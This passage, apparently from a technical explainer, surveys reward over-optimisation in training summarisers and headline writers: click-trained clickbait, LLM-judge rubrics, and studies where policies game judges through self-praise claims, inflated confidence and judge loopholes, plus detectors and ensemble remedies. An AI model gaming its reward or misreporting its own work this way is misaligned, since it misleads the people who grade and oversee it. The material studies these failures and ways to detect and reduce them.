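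Gao's largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on its choices. Its formula predicts quality from the amount of preference data and the KL divergence, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula still fit when they changed the model sizes, added noise to the labels, or replaced best-of-n with a method that shifts the whole policy towards high-scoring texts.

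This supports the view that over-optimisation follows regular patterns well beyond the original setup. It is weaker evidence about large reward models, because only the gold model was much larger than before. The largest proxy, which the policy was optimised against, was barely bigger than Gao's. Gao's results suggest that a 70-billion-parameter proxy would tolerate more optimisation, since β shrank steadily with size. However, Gao and colleagues caution against extrapolating to policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, where the pattern might not hold.

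### Errors in the reward model and errors in the raters

A summary can receive an undeserved reward because the reward model failed to predict what the raters would choose, or because it correctly predicted that they would choose badly.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) give clear examples of a failed prediction in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*. They trained summarisers of Reddit posts for different tastes, including one for readers who want to be entertained. GPT-3.5, prompted to act as such a reader, supplied the preferences, and a reward model learned to predict them. The summariser trained on that reward model wrote summaries that repeated a vulgar insult over and over, as if the poster were describing themselves.

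| Post | Score of the repeated insult | Score of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-esteem and binge eating | 5.40 | −0.76 |
| Whether to get therapy | 7.75 | 0.90 |
| Awkward behaviour towards an ex | 5.03 | 6.44 |

If the reward model was trained with the usual loss, the score gap in the first row means it predicted a 99.8% chance that the insulting summary would be preferred. But when the researchers gave the summaries to GPT-3.5, whose preferences the reward model was trained to imitate, it chose the reference in all three cases and described one of the insulting summaries as nonsensical. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem and don't report how often it occurred.

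The copying policy of Ziegler and colleagues may be an example of the opposite failure, because the labellers did prefer its summaries. Later work by Stiennon and colleagues helps show how far those labellers were at fault. On CNN/DailyMail, their better-trained labellers also rated the first three sentences of an article above the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 out of 7. The researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which the labellers favoured the copied sentences by at least 3 points. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. So labellers often had good reason to prefer copied text when judging news summaries.

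On Reddit, by contrast, Ziegler's labellers preferred the first three sentences of a post to the reference summary in 97% of comparisons, while the better-trained labellers rated simple copying poorly. This suggests that the earlier group rewarded copying for its own sake. The comparison isn't perfect, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed many weak references from the Reddit data.

The problem also occurs outside text. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so. A reward model trained on labellers like Hosking's crowd workers, who missed most of the errors in assertive text, could learn to miss the same errors, and comparing its scores with those workers' judgements wouldn't reveal this.

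The two failures need different remedies. More preference pairs, a larger reward model or the average of several reward models can bring the scores closer to the raters' choices. None of these helps when the raters are wrong, and a more accurate reward model would train the policy to repeat their mistakes more reliably. Gao's experiments can't detect this second failure, because the gold model's choices count as correct by definition.

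A developer can find out whether a flaw comes from the reward model or from the labellers' own judgements by showing the policy's highest-scoring summaries to the original labellers. If the labellers reject them, the reward model is at fault. If they approve, someone still has to check the summaries against the source, with enough time to notice errors such as a missing "not".

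## Headlines trained on clicks

A news site can collect preference data from its readers' clicks on headlines, without hiring labellers. Clicks are plentiful, and they record what people do rather than what they say they like. The main public source of such data is the Upworthy Research Archive, which covers 32,487 tests that the US publisher Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015.

### From a headline test to a preference pair

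In an A/B test, a site shows randomly chosen visitors different versions of the same thing. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) describes how Upworthy did this with headlines. Editors prepared several headlines for an article, and the site showed each to roughly the same number of visitors and counted views and clicks. The site then showed the winning headline to everyone else.

To make a preference pair, a developer takes two headlines from the same test and labels the one with the higher click rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. Because the article is the same and visitors are assigned at random, a real difference in click rate must come from the headline.

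Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, gives an example from an article about the death penalty:

| Headline | Views | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short one that puts the cost of a legal execution at $3 million | 3,017 | 19 | 0.63% |
| A longer one about executing innocent people, ending "But This?" | 2,974 | 26 | 0.87% |

The second rate is 38% higher (39% before rounding), and Sudhir attributes the difference to framing. But it could easily be chance. The usual test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, where p is the overall click rate, 45/5,991:

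z = (0.00874 − 0.00630) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/3,017 + 1/2,974)) = 1.1

A difference normally counts as statistically significant when z is above 1.96. If the two headlines were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 27% of tests. Upworthy would have needed about 20,000 views per headline to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Most of its tests were nearly as small. According to Ye and colleagues, Upworthy didn't calculate in advance how many views a test needed. In the 17,681 tests that compared only headlines, each version averaged about 3,590 views and 48 clicks. At those averages, the difference between two click rates has to be about 40% of the typical rate to be statistically significant. If a site tested four equally good headlines, the highest click rate would exceed the lowest by an average of 29% of the typical rate through luck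 alone.

A developer can keep only the significant pairs. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, took the most clearly separated pair from each test, and that pair was significant in 67% of the tests in their evaluation period. Some of those differences are probably due to chance too, since about 20% of tests with four equally good headlines would contain at least one significant pair. Jung and An also dropped all tests from late June 2013 to early January 2014 because the archive's creators had found a fault in how Upworthy assigned visitors during those months.

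A preference pair also omits how much better the winning headline did. In Jung and An's example about whether Batman has a mental illness, the click rates were 1.20% and 0.27%. That pair would have the same form as the death-penalty pair, although the evidence for its winner is far stronger. Training on the counts of views and clicks keeps this information. In their experiments, a model trained this way predicted the winner in 87.4% of pairs, compared with 85.5% for a model trained only on which headline won.

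### What a click leaves out

Upworthy's visitors saw only the headline, sometimes with an image, before clicking. Neither the article's content nor a reader's disappointment after opening it could therefore influence the click.

Suppose a site tests two of the drug-trial headlines on 3,500 visitors each. A ("Older patients who took the drug died as often as others") gets 35 clicks and C ("Shocking failure: drug leaves older patients to die") gets 63. This difference is statistically significant, so the preference pair correctly records that C attracts more clicks. Some of the 63 readers may feel cheated when they find that the drug just didn't help, but their clicks count the same as anyone else's. B, the false headline, could also beat A, because a drug that prevents deaths is more exciting news.

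Some people don't click because they learned what they wanted from the headline. Headline A gives the trial's main result, so some readers may have no reason to open the article. "What happened when 4,000 older people took this drug" withholds the result and would probably get more clicks. Training on clicks can therefore make headlines less informative even if every word in them is true.

Developers could use a signal measured after the click, such as reading time, but it may be harder to learn from. Jung and An's models correctly predicted from text which of two short videos would get more likes per view 71.8% of the time. On another collection of videos, their accuracy for watch time was 56.2%, not far above chance.

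### How well a model can predict clicks

Models can learn patterns in clicks. When Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, which of two headlines a reader would click, it chose correctly for 53.7% of 2,892 pairs. After training on the results of earlier tests, it chose correctly for 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, reached 72.1% when asked once without such training. Ye and colleagues also showed pairs with significant differences in clicks to people, whose choices were not significantly better than guessing.

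The 86.5% figure applies only to pairs with clear differences. In whole tests, which had about four headlines each, the trained model picked the one with the highest click rate 46% of the time. No model could do this perfectly, because some headlines win by chance.

Asking a language model to imitate a reader is a poor substitute for click data. Headlines with question marks lost more often than other headlines for the same article, but the untrained Qwen model tended to choose them. The trained model learned to avoid them, but it learned the tastes of one publisher's readers between 2013 and 2015, most of whom came from social media. Other readers might like questions more.

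Publishers can use such predictions without letting a model write anything. Ye and colleagues treat each prediction as the result of a small earlier test, then show the more promising headlines to more visitors as real clicks come in. In simulations on the Upworthy data, this method got 8–9% more clicks than ordinary A/B testing when there were few visitors, and 4–5% more when there were many. The method still favours whatever gets clicked, but only among headlines that editors have already approved.

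### How training on headline tests made "shocking" common

The risk is greater when a model writes the headlines. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2026) proposed a way to train a headline-writing model on A/B tests without pushing it towards clickbait. The results below come from the project's newest abstract, *From What Works to Why It Works*, which covers 23,437 tested headlines.

Standard DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also made the language more hyperbolic. According to Sudhir's slides, clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model overused its five most frequent words and almost stopped using words outside the 500 most frequent.

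A small advantage in the data could be enough to cause this. Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds of "shocking" appearing by about 110. In the formula for the best policy, a reward advantage of r multiplies the odds by e^(r/β). If β is 0.1 (an assumed value), r only has to be 0.47, because e^4.7 is about 110. An advantage of 0.47 means winning 62% of comparisons, so if headlines with "shocking" won that often against otherwise equal ones, the best policy would use the word in nearly half its headlines.

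The Upworthy tests also measured the effect of "shocking" when few headlines used it. Readers who saw the word on every second story would probably start to ignore it, but the tests could not show this because each one changed the headline of a single article. "Shocking" also fits almost any bad news, so a model can add it without learning anything about the story.

### Searching for reasons why headlines win

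Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's remedy is to give the model explanations of why headlines succeed as well as examples of which ones did. Their method finds the explanations in the same A/B tests:

1. A reasoning model reads a small batch of preference pairs and suggests why the winning headlines did better. It might propose that they open a curiosity gap, build the story around a protagonist, or include details that matter to the audience.
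2. The researchers test each hypothesis by measuring how it affects the quality of generated headlines across all the training data. This removes explanations that fit only a few pairs.
3. A search over combinations picks the set of hypotheses that works best together, since two good ones may overlap or conflict.
4. The chosen hypotheses go into a block of text called K, and the researchers fine-tune the headline writer with K as part of its input.

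According to the abstract, β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and K limits where it moves. A larger β would also have made "shocking" rarer, but it would have limited useful changes too. K may work by providing a broader explanation for why some headlines win. If the input already says that a good headline focuses on a protagonist, training can make that pattern more likely across many wordings and rely less on one word.

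Human evaluators preferred the headlines from the version with K in 38% of cases, preferred those from standard fine-tuning in 31.5%, and chose neither in 30.5%. When they did choose, they picked the version with K about 55% of the time. This advantage is modest but statistically significant (p < 0.001). It is smaller than in earlier accounts of the project, which gave 44% against about 30%.

The reductions in clickbait and hyperbole may matter more to an editor, since the method achieved them without targeting either. The researchers also tried a direct penalty for clickbait, advice from human experts, and hypotheses from four other automatic methods, but none of these improved every quality they measured. The method helped most when training data was scarce, and Sudhir reports much higher engagement scores with only 25% of the A/B tests.

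Whether real readers would click more on these headlines is less certain. People in Ye and colleagues' survey couldn't tell which headlines had won, so evaluators' preferences are weak evidence about clicks. A new A/B test with the generated headlines would be better evidence, but neither the abstract nor the slides report one.

The abstract gives no result for faithfulness either. Some of the hypotheses could encourage misleading headlines. For example, the headline "What happened when 4,000 older people took this drug" opens a curiosity gap without using "shocking" or hyperbole, but it leaves out the result.

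The hypotheses may also be specific to Upworthy, because they are chosen and checked on data from that one publisher. *Words That Work*, another project that used language models to generate hypotheses about headlines, went further by testing some of its hypotheses on 1,600 separate A/B tests and over 5,000 social media posts.

### Rewarding sensational headlines

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, had no A/B tests, so they built a reward from comment counts. They trained a small classifier on Chinese news headlines, labelling those that had attracted many comments as sensational and those written by a summarisation program as not sensational. On 100 headlines labelled by 11 people, the classifier was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for always answering "sensational". Since all the negative examples came from a program, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise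 machine-written text.

When the researchers trained a headline-writing model to maximise the classifier's score, it learned to produce nonsense that scored well. The classifier gave 0.99996 out of 1 to a headline that reads, in translation, "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction".

Like Paulus and colleagues with ROUGE, they solved this by combining the reward with ordinary training, in which the model imitates human-written headlines. Their balance depends on the example:

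loss = (1 − s) × reward loss + s × imitation loss

Here s is the classifier's score for the human-written headline. The model mostly imitates a headline that scores 0.9. If a headline scores 0.1, imitating it would teach the model to write dull headlines, so the reward gets 90% of the weight. But so many headlines scored near zero that the reward still dominated and produced some unnatural phrases. The researchers then removed all headlines scoring below 0.1.

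Ten people judged headlines for 50 articles. The table shows the percentage of judgements that called each kind of headline sensational or fluent.

| Headlines | Sensational | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.6 | 80.0 |
| Reward and imitation, always weighted equally | 51.8 | 79.4 |
| Reward and imitation, weighted by example | 60.8 | 79.4 |
| Written by people | 57.8 | 80.6 |

The method therefore made headlines more sensational with almost no loss of fluency. Nobody rated whether they were faithful. The researchers used ROUGE to check relevance, and ROUGE-1 hardly changed (34.28, compared with 34.51 for imitation only), but one false word would barely affect the score.

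The published examples suggest that this was a serious omission. For one article, the imitation model wrote a headline about the trap of economic recovery in India, while the new model wrote "Will India become the next China?" If the first headline was accurate, the second turned a warning into a hopeful question. The new model also added "In Serious Trouble!" to the headline of a report about black spots in photos from a Nikon camera. Imitating human headlines kept the grammar intact, but it couldn't prevent sensationalism when the training gave the most weight to the most sensational headlines.

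### Penalising clickbait while the headline is being written

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, leave the language model unchanged and control its choice of words instead. They start from a plain headline and use two classifiers to guide the rewriting. One estimates how likely the text so far is to become clickbait, and the other detects tactics such as curiosity or emotional framing. Each possible next word gets a score:

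log(model's probability) + λ₁ × engagement score − λ₂ × clickbait score

Raising λ₁ makes the headline livelier, and raising λ₂ makes it more restrained. Suppose the model, starting a headline for the drug trial, gives "Shocking" a probability of 0.30 and "Drug" 0.20, and their clickbait scores are 0.9 and 0.1 (invented figures). If we ignore the engagement score and set λ₂ to 1, the formula multiplies each probability by e^(−clickbait score). "Shocking" falls to 0.12 and "Drug" to 0.18, so "Drug" becomes more likely. Because clickbait scores run from 0 to 1, this setting can't change the odds between two words by more than a factor of e, or about 2.7. A sensational word that the model favours by more than that will remain the more likely choice.

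Aperstein and colleagues trained their classifiers on real Reuters headlines, which served as the neutral examples, and on clickbait versions that GPT-4o-mini wrote using up to three specified tactics per headline. On similar headlines held back from training, the clickbait classifier's area under the curve was above 0.99. However, a classifier could do well on this test by separating Reuters' style from GPT-4o-mini's. Clickbait written by people would be a harder test.

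The tactic labels are also doubtful because they record which tactic the prompt requested, whether or not GPT-4o-mini used it. When asked for a list or superlative, it wrote "The dramatic truth behind migrant stowaways caught on a ferry", which contains neither.

Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the penalty gives headlines that are more restrained and more faithful. Their evidence is five sets of example rewrites, with no human ratings or click data, and some of the examples point the other way:

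| Original | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says. | What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin? | Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers? |
| Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling. | Venezuela's Desperate Situation Ignites a Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets. | Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck. |

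In the first row, the penalised version drops the amount and hints at a cost to taxpayers that the original doesn't mention. In the second row, the penalised version is at least as dramatic as the one without the penalty. The system works from the original headline and doesn't check its output against the article, so the formula doesn't penalise unsupported claims that are calmly worded.

### Machine-written headlines at Apple and Google

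Apple and Google have both shown the public generated headlines. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that condensed news alerts showed some users a false summary, under the BBC's name, saying that the man accused of murdering the head of UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

Google began testing generated headlines in Discover, its personalised news feed, in December 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* reports that the company first called this a small experiment and, about a month later, a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". By March 2026, Google was also testing rewritten headlines in its main search results.

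Staff at The Verge, a technology news site, found that Google had changed several of their headlines. In one, the writer had tried a "cheat on everything" AI tool that "didn't help me cheat on anything". Google shortened it to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which removed the verdict and left the product's slogan. Like B's missing "not", the cut changes the headline's meaning for a reader. Another article appeared under the title "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again", a phrase that appears nowhere in its text. Tech Times' *Google Expands AI-Generated Headlines From Discover to Search* (2026) describes a third case, in which a headline about Lego's Smart Bricks lost its details about sensors and battery limitations.

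The rewritten search headlines carried no notice that Google had changed them, so readers would naturally blame the publisher for any distortion. Google had changed page titles in search results for years, but its older system used rules to select text that was already on the page or in links to it. The company said a wider launch of the new headlines might not use generative AI.

Google said it wanted to match titles to what users search for and to encourage engagement with web pages, so clicks may have been part of how it judged the test. But there is no public evidence that Google or Apple trained these features on clicks, and the full details of their training aren't public. The false BBC alert could have come from an ordinary summarisation error, without any reward for engagement.

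## Training against language-model judges and rubrics

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can compute the training reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Summaries have no single right answer to check. A reward model can score them, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that reward models tend to overfit superficial features. That paper instead uses an LLM judge, which grades each text against a checklist specific to its prompt. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), other researchers have since used rubrics to train models on open-ended questions and complex instructions.

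A developer can read a rubric to see what it rewards, and can change an item without collecting new labels. But Wang, Tian and colleagues note that the policy learns from another model's approximation of what people value, including that model's biases.

### From a rubric to a reward

Each item in the rubric has a weight. The judge decides whether the text meets each item, yes or no, and a program combines the answers:

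reward = (weights of desirable items present + weights of faults avoided) / total weight

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy generates several texts for each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a developer writes four items for the drug trial, all of them things a summary should include. The table compares A with two longer summaries:

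- **Fuller:** "The drug did not reduce deaths in older patients, but it eased pain in some."
- **Promotional:** "In a landmark trial of 4,000 people over 70, the drug eased pain in some patients. It did not reduce deaths, but doctors expect longer treatment to save lives."

| Item | Weight | A | Fuller | Promotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction in deaths | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pain relief in some patients | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
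| Number of people in the trial | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Age of the patients | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.4** | **0.7** | **1.0** |

The judge correctly gives the promotional summary full marks under this rubric, because the summary includes all four facts. It also calls the trial a landmark and says what doctors expect. Neither claim is in the source, but no rubric item covers invented claims. A and the jargon-heavy D also get the same reward, because no item covers clarity.

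Developers often have a language model write the rubrics, and these rubrics can have similar gaps. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), the generated rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that does this but adds a false claim still gets full reward.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-OSS-120B is more accurate but much more expensive to run, which is partly why developers still use weaker judges.

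A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, without influencing the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the items that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

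| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, the model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score ended at 0.316, close to its peak. The exploitation rates of larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also rose by about 25 percentage points under GPT-4o-mini.

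A rising exploitation rate doesn't necessarily mean the judge is making more mistakes. Suppose 60 new credits are deserved and 40 are not, which gives a rate of 40% if the weights are equal. If the policy later runs out of real improvements and earns only 20 deserved credits, 40 undeserved ones give a rate of 67%. The rate measures how much of what the policy is currently learning is wrong, and the decline on HealthBench shows that learning the wrong things did harm.

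The panel is also an imperfect standard. When the researchers compared the models with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' grades about as well as the panel members did (80 on a 100-point agreement score, against 79 to 81). Some of the grades counted as its errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the panel. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less, scoring 76 for medicine and 75 for science, so the difference between the two judges is better supported than either one's exploitation rate.

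The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The drug trial can illustrate all three main groups:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of an item that had several parts. If one item required both the result on deaths and the pain relief, a summary with only the pain relief might pass.
- In 35%, it filled in something the text left out. "The drug eased pain" might pass for "eased pain in some patients".
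- In 29%, it matched the text too loosely. B might get credit for the result on deaths because it mentions the drug and deaths, although it reverses the finding.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

Running three models throughout training may cost too much, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable the same answers became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In every main run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. The gains from training were modest. On medical questions, the untrained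 model with the rubric in its prompt scored 0.75 with the panel, higher than the trained model ever scored without the rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge can't fix a gap in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when it judged without them.

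The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubrics. The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in other ways:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The judges in this second comparison also had criteria. Their prompt listed these qualities, along with safety, and instructed them to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. A prompt with less emphasis on errors and padding might have produced a smaller reversal. Still, most people would want a medical answer to meet those criteria, which had little weight in the rubrics.

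In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to items that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind of item to 42.5%, while its rate on the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers to medical questions became 2.8 times as long.

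The drug-trial rubric shows why a small penalty may not help. Suppose the developer adds a fifth item, worth one point, for avoiding claims that the source doesn't support. The item has 9% of the total weight, close to the share in the real rubrics. The promotional summary scores 10/11, or 0.91, and the fuller summary 8/11, or 0.73. The fuller summary would win only if the new item were worth more than three points.

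Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether different weights would have prevented the decline, so the link between the weights and the loss of quality is a correlation. They also trained each configuration only once, and none of the tasks was summarisation. Still, even under a strict word limit, a summariser could use its words to satisfy rubric items.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, several biases can affect the reward at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by adding a known bias themselves. One judge graded each answer against the rubric, and a second checked for a single pattern:

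training reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the pattern is present

The rubric score is the measure of quality, although the judge that assigns it has its own undetected biases. The four rewarded patterns were particular words, phrases of blessing, a set format and self-praise. A summariser could earn the self-praise bonus by ending with "This summary accurately covers every key finding."

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, with one planted bias per run. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the step by which the training reward had pulled away from the rubric score and the gaming pattern had become common among high-scoring answers. The exact step depends on the thresholds. For the format bias, it ranges from step 301 to step 443.

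| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, before any gaming, is the odds of finding the pattern in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. Within each task, gaming began earlier for patterns with higher ratios. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on real quality reinforces a pattern that already tends to occur in good answers. With only three biases per task, this order would occur in both tasks by chance 1 time in 36, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

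In some runs, gaming left the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

Self-praise can also develop without a planted bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when it had left out the explanation the prompt asked for, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. By step 600, the judge gave all eight answers full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the policy could no longer learn from the rubric score which answer was best.

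Researchers can also use the planted biases to test detectors, because the onset of gaming is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs without being told which bias they had planted. It compares early and late answers, proposes a pattern that might be earning undeserved reward, counts how often the pattern occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread. Across the six runs with gaming, the best version's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format run. Monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect gaming in three of the six runs. This comparison includes only runs with gaming, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

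### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

A judge can have a serious flaw that never matters in training because the policy never produces the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two measurements, which they take before training:

exposure = share of the policy's answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

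Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards. Suppose a summariser writes 256 summaries per step. It drops "in some" from the pain result in 10% of them, and the judge accepts 80% of those. It drops the "not" from the result on deaths in 0.5%, and the judge accepts 95% of those. The first error earns about 20 rewards per step and the second about 1. Training would probably spread the missing "in some" first, even though the judge is worse at catching the missing "not".

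Lyu and colleagues tested this idea on mathematics problems, using a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and seven judges. They tracked 14 known patterns, including meaningless text and unsupported claims of correctness. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one pattern. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern that the judge wrongly accepted most often came first in only 6, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

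A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. On ordinary answers, one judge was 97.9% accurate and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge accepted some of the patterns far more often. A developer who chooses a judge by its average agreement with people could therefore pick the more exploitable one.

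All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer gets a training signal of

√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers, roughly the rate for hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, roughly the rate for easy ones. A trick that works has much more influence on the policy when few honest attempts succeed.

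However, the patterns were too rare to matter until Lyu and colleagues planted them. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers contained one. In 33 of the 36 main runs, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on data that included all 14 patterns, with the planted examples making up about a quarter of the total. The other three runs had no planted patterns and showed no exploitation. The researchers also planted the patterns at widely different rates, which gave frequency more chance to affect the result than it might have in practice. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure again identified the first one exploited every time.

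Exposure predicts only the first pattern. In several runs, that pattern later gave way to a second one that the judge accepted more often. Developers also need to know which patterns to look for. This is harder with summaries than with mathematics because someone has to read the source to confirm that the judge was wrong, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer.

### Two cases with summaries

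LinkedIn trained a model to summarise each member's profile and job-search activity in a short paragraph that other programs use to recommend jobs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward, which came from a larger language model's predictions instead of a rubric. The larger model read the summary and a job posting, and predicted whether the member had applied. One version of the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another also depended on the larger model's confidence:

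reward = log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of the wrong answer)

A correct prediction receives a reward of 0.4 at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so the summariser increases its reward by making the larger model more confident. It learned to stress the member's recent activity and leave out much of the rest of the profile. One published example, based on synthetic data, describes the member's relevance score for certain jobs as "extremely high". That sentence adds no facts about the member and seems aimed at the model giving the reward.

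The limits on the reward may have made this worse. Arora and colleagues capped it at 6 and set a minimum of −4, and half the members in the training data applied. Summaries that always made the larger model almost certain of "yes" would score 6 on half the examples and −4 on the other half, for an average of 1. Uninformative summaries that left the model at 50% would average 0. Unfounded confidence could therefore raise the reward even when it was wrong half the time. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, and attributes the gaming to the model's focus on whatever raises confidence most.

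OpenAI's o1 model graded the summaries, and human annotators checked its grades:

| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |

Without a length limit, the summaries also grew so quickly that the researchers stopped training early. Penalizing length above 150 tokens kept it stable. In a two-week test on LinkedIn's job search, summaries generated with such controls raised job applications by 1.2% compared with the hand-built descriptions used before.

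*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewards summaries whose topics match those of the source articles. A language model extracts topic phrases from the articles and the summary, and the reward measures how closely the two sets match, using embeddings much as BERTScore does. A policy could game this reward by repeating topic words, but two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no such repetition. If the sample was representative, the true share of summaries with this problem is probably below about 1.5%.

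The training also rewarded summaries for staying near a target length, which Li and colleagues think helped. In early trials, some summaries were five times that length. But the manual check covered only repeated topic words, and the reward can't detect many false claims. B and the reference summary of the drug trial are both about a drug, deaths and older patients, so they would probably get nearly the same topic score.

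## Changes to the reward and to training that reduce gaming

LinkedIn's penalty on long summaries is one of the simplest ways to fix a reward that a policy has learned to game. Researchers have also combined several reward models, rewarded specific qualities such as faithfulness, and changed the preference pairs that reward models learn from. Most of these changes help, but several have caused new problems.

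### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same text. Models trained on the same preference pairs from different random starting points tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar text, so if one model scores a bad summary too highly, the others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which lowers the reward when the scores differ.

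The table applies these rules to three summaries of the drug trial, with invented scores and λ set to 0.5. The overstated summary is "The drug eased pain in older patients", which leaves out "some".

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
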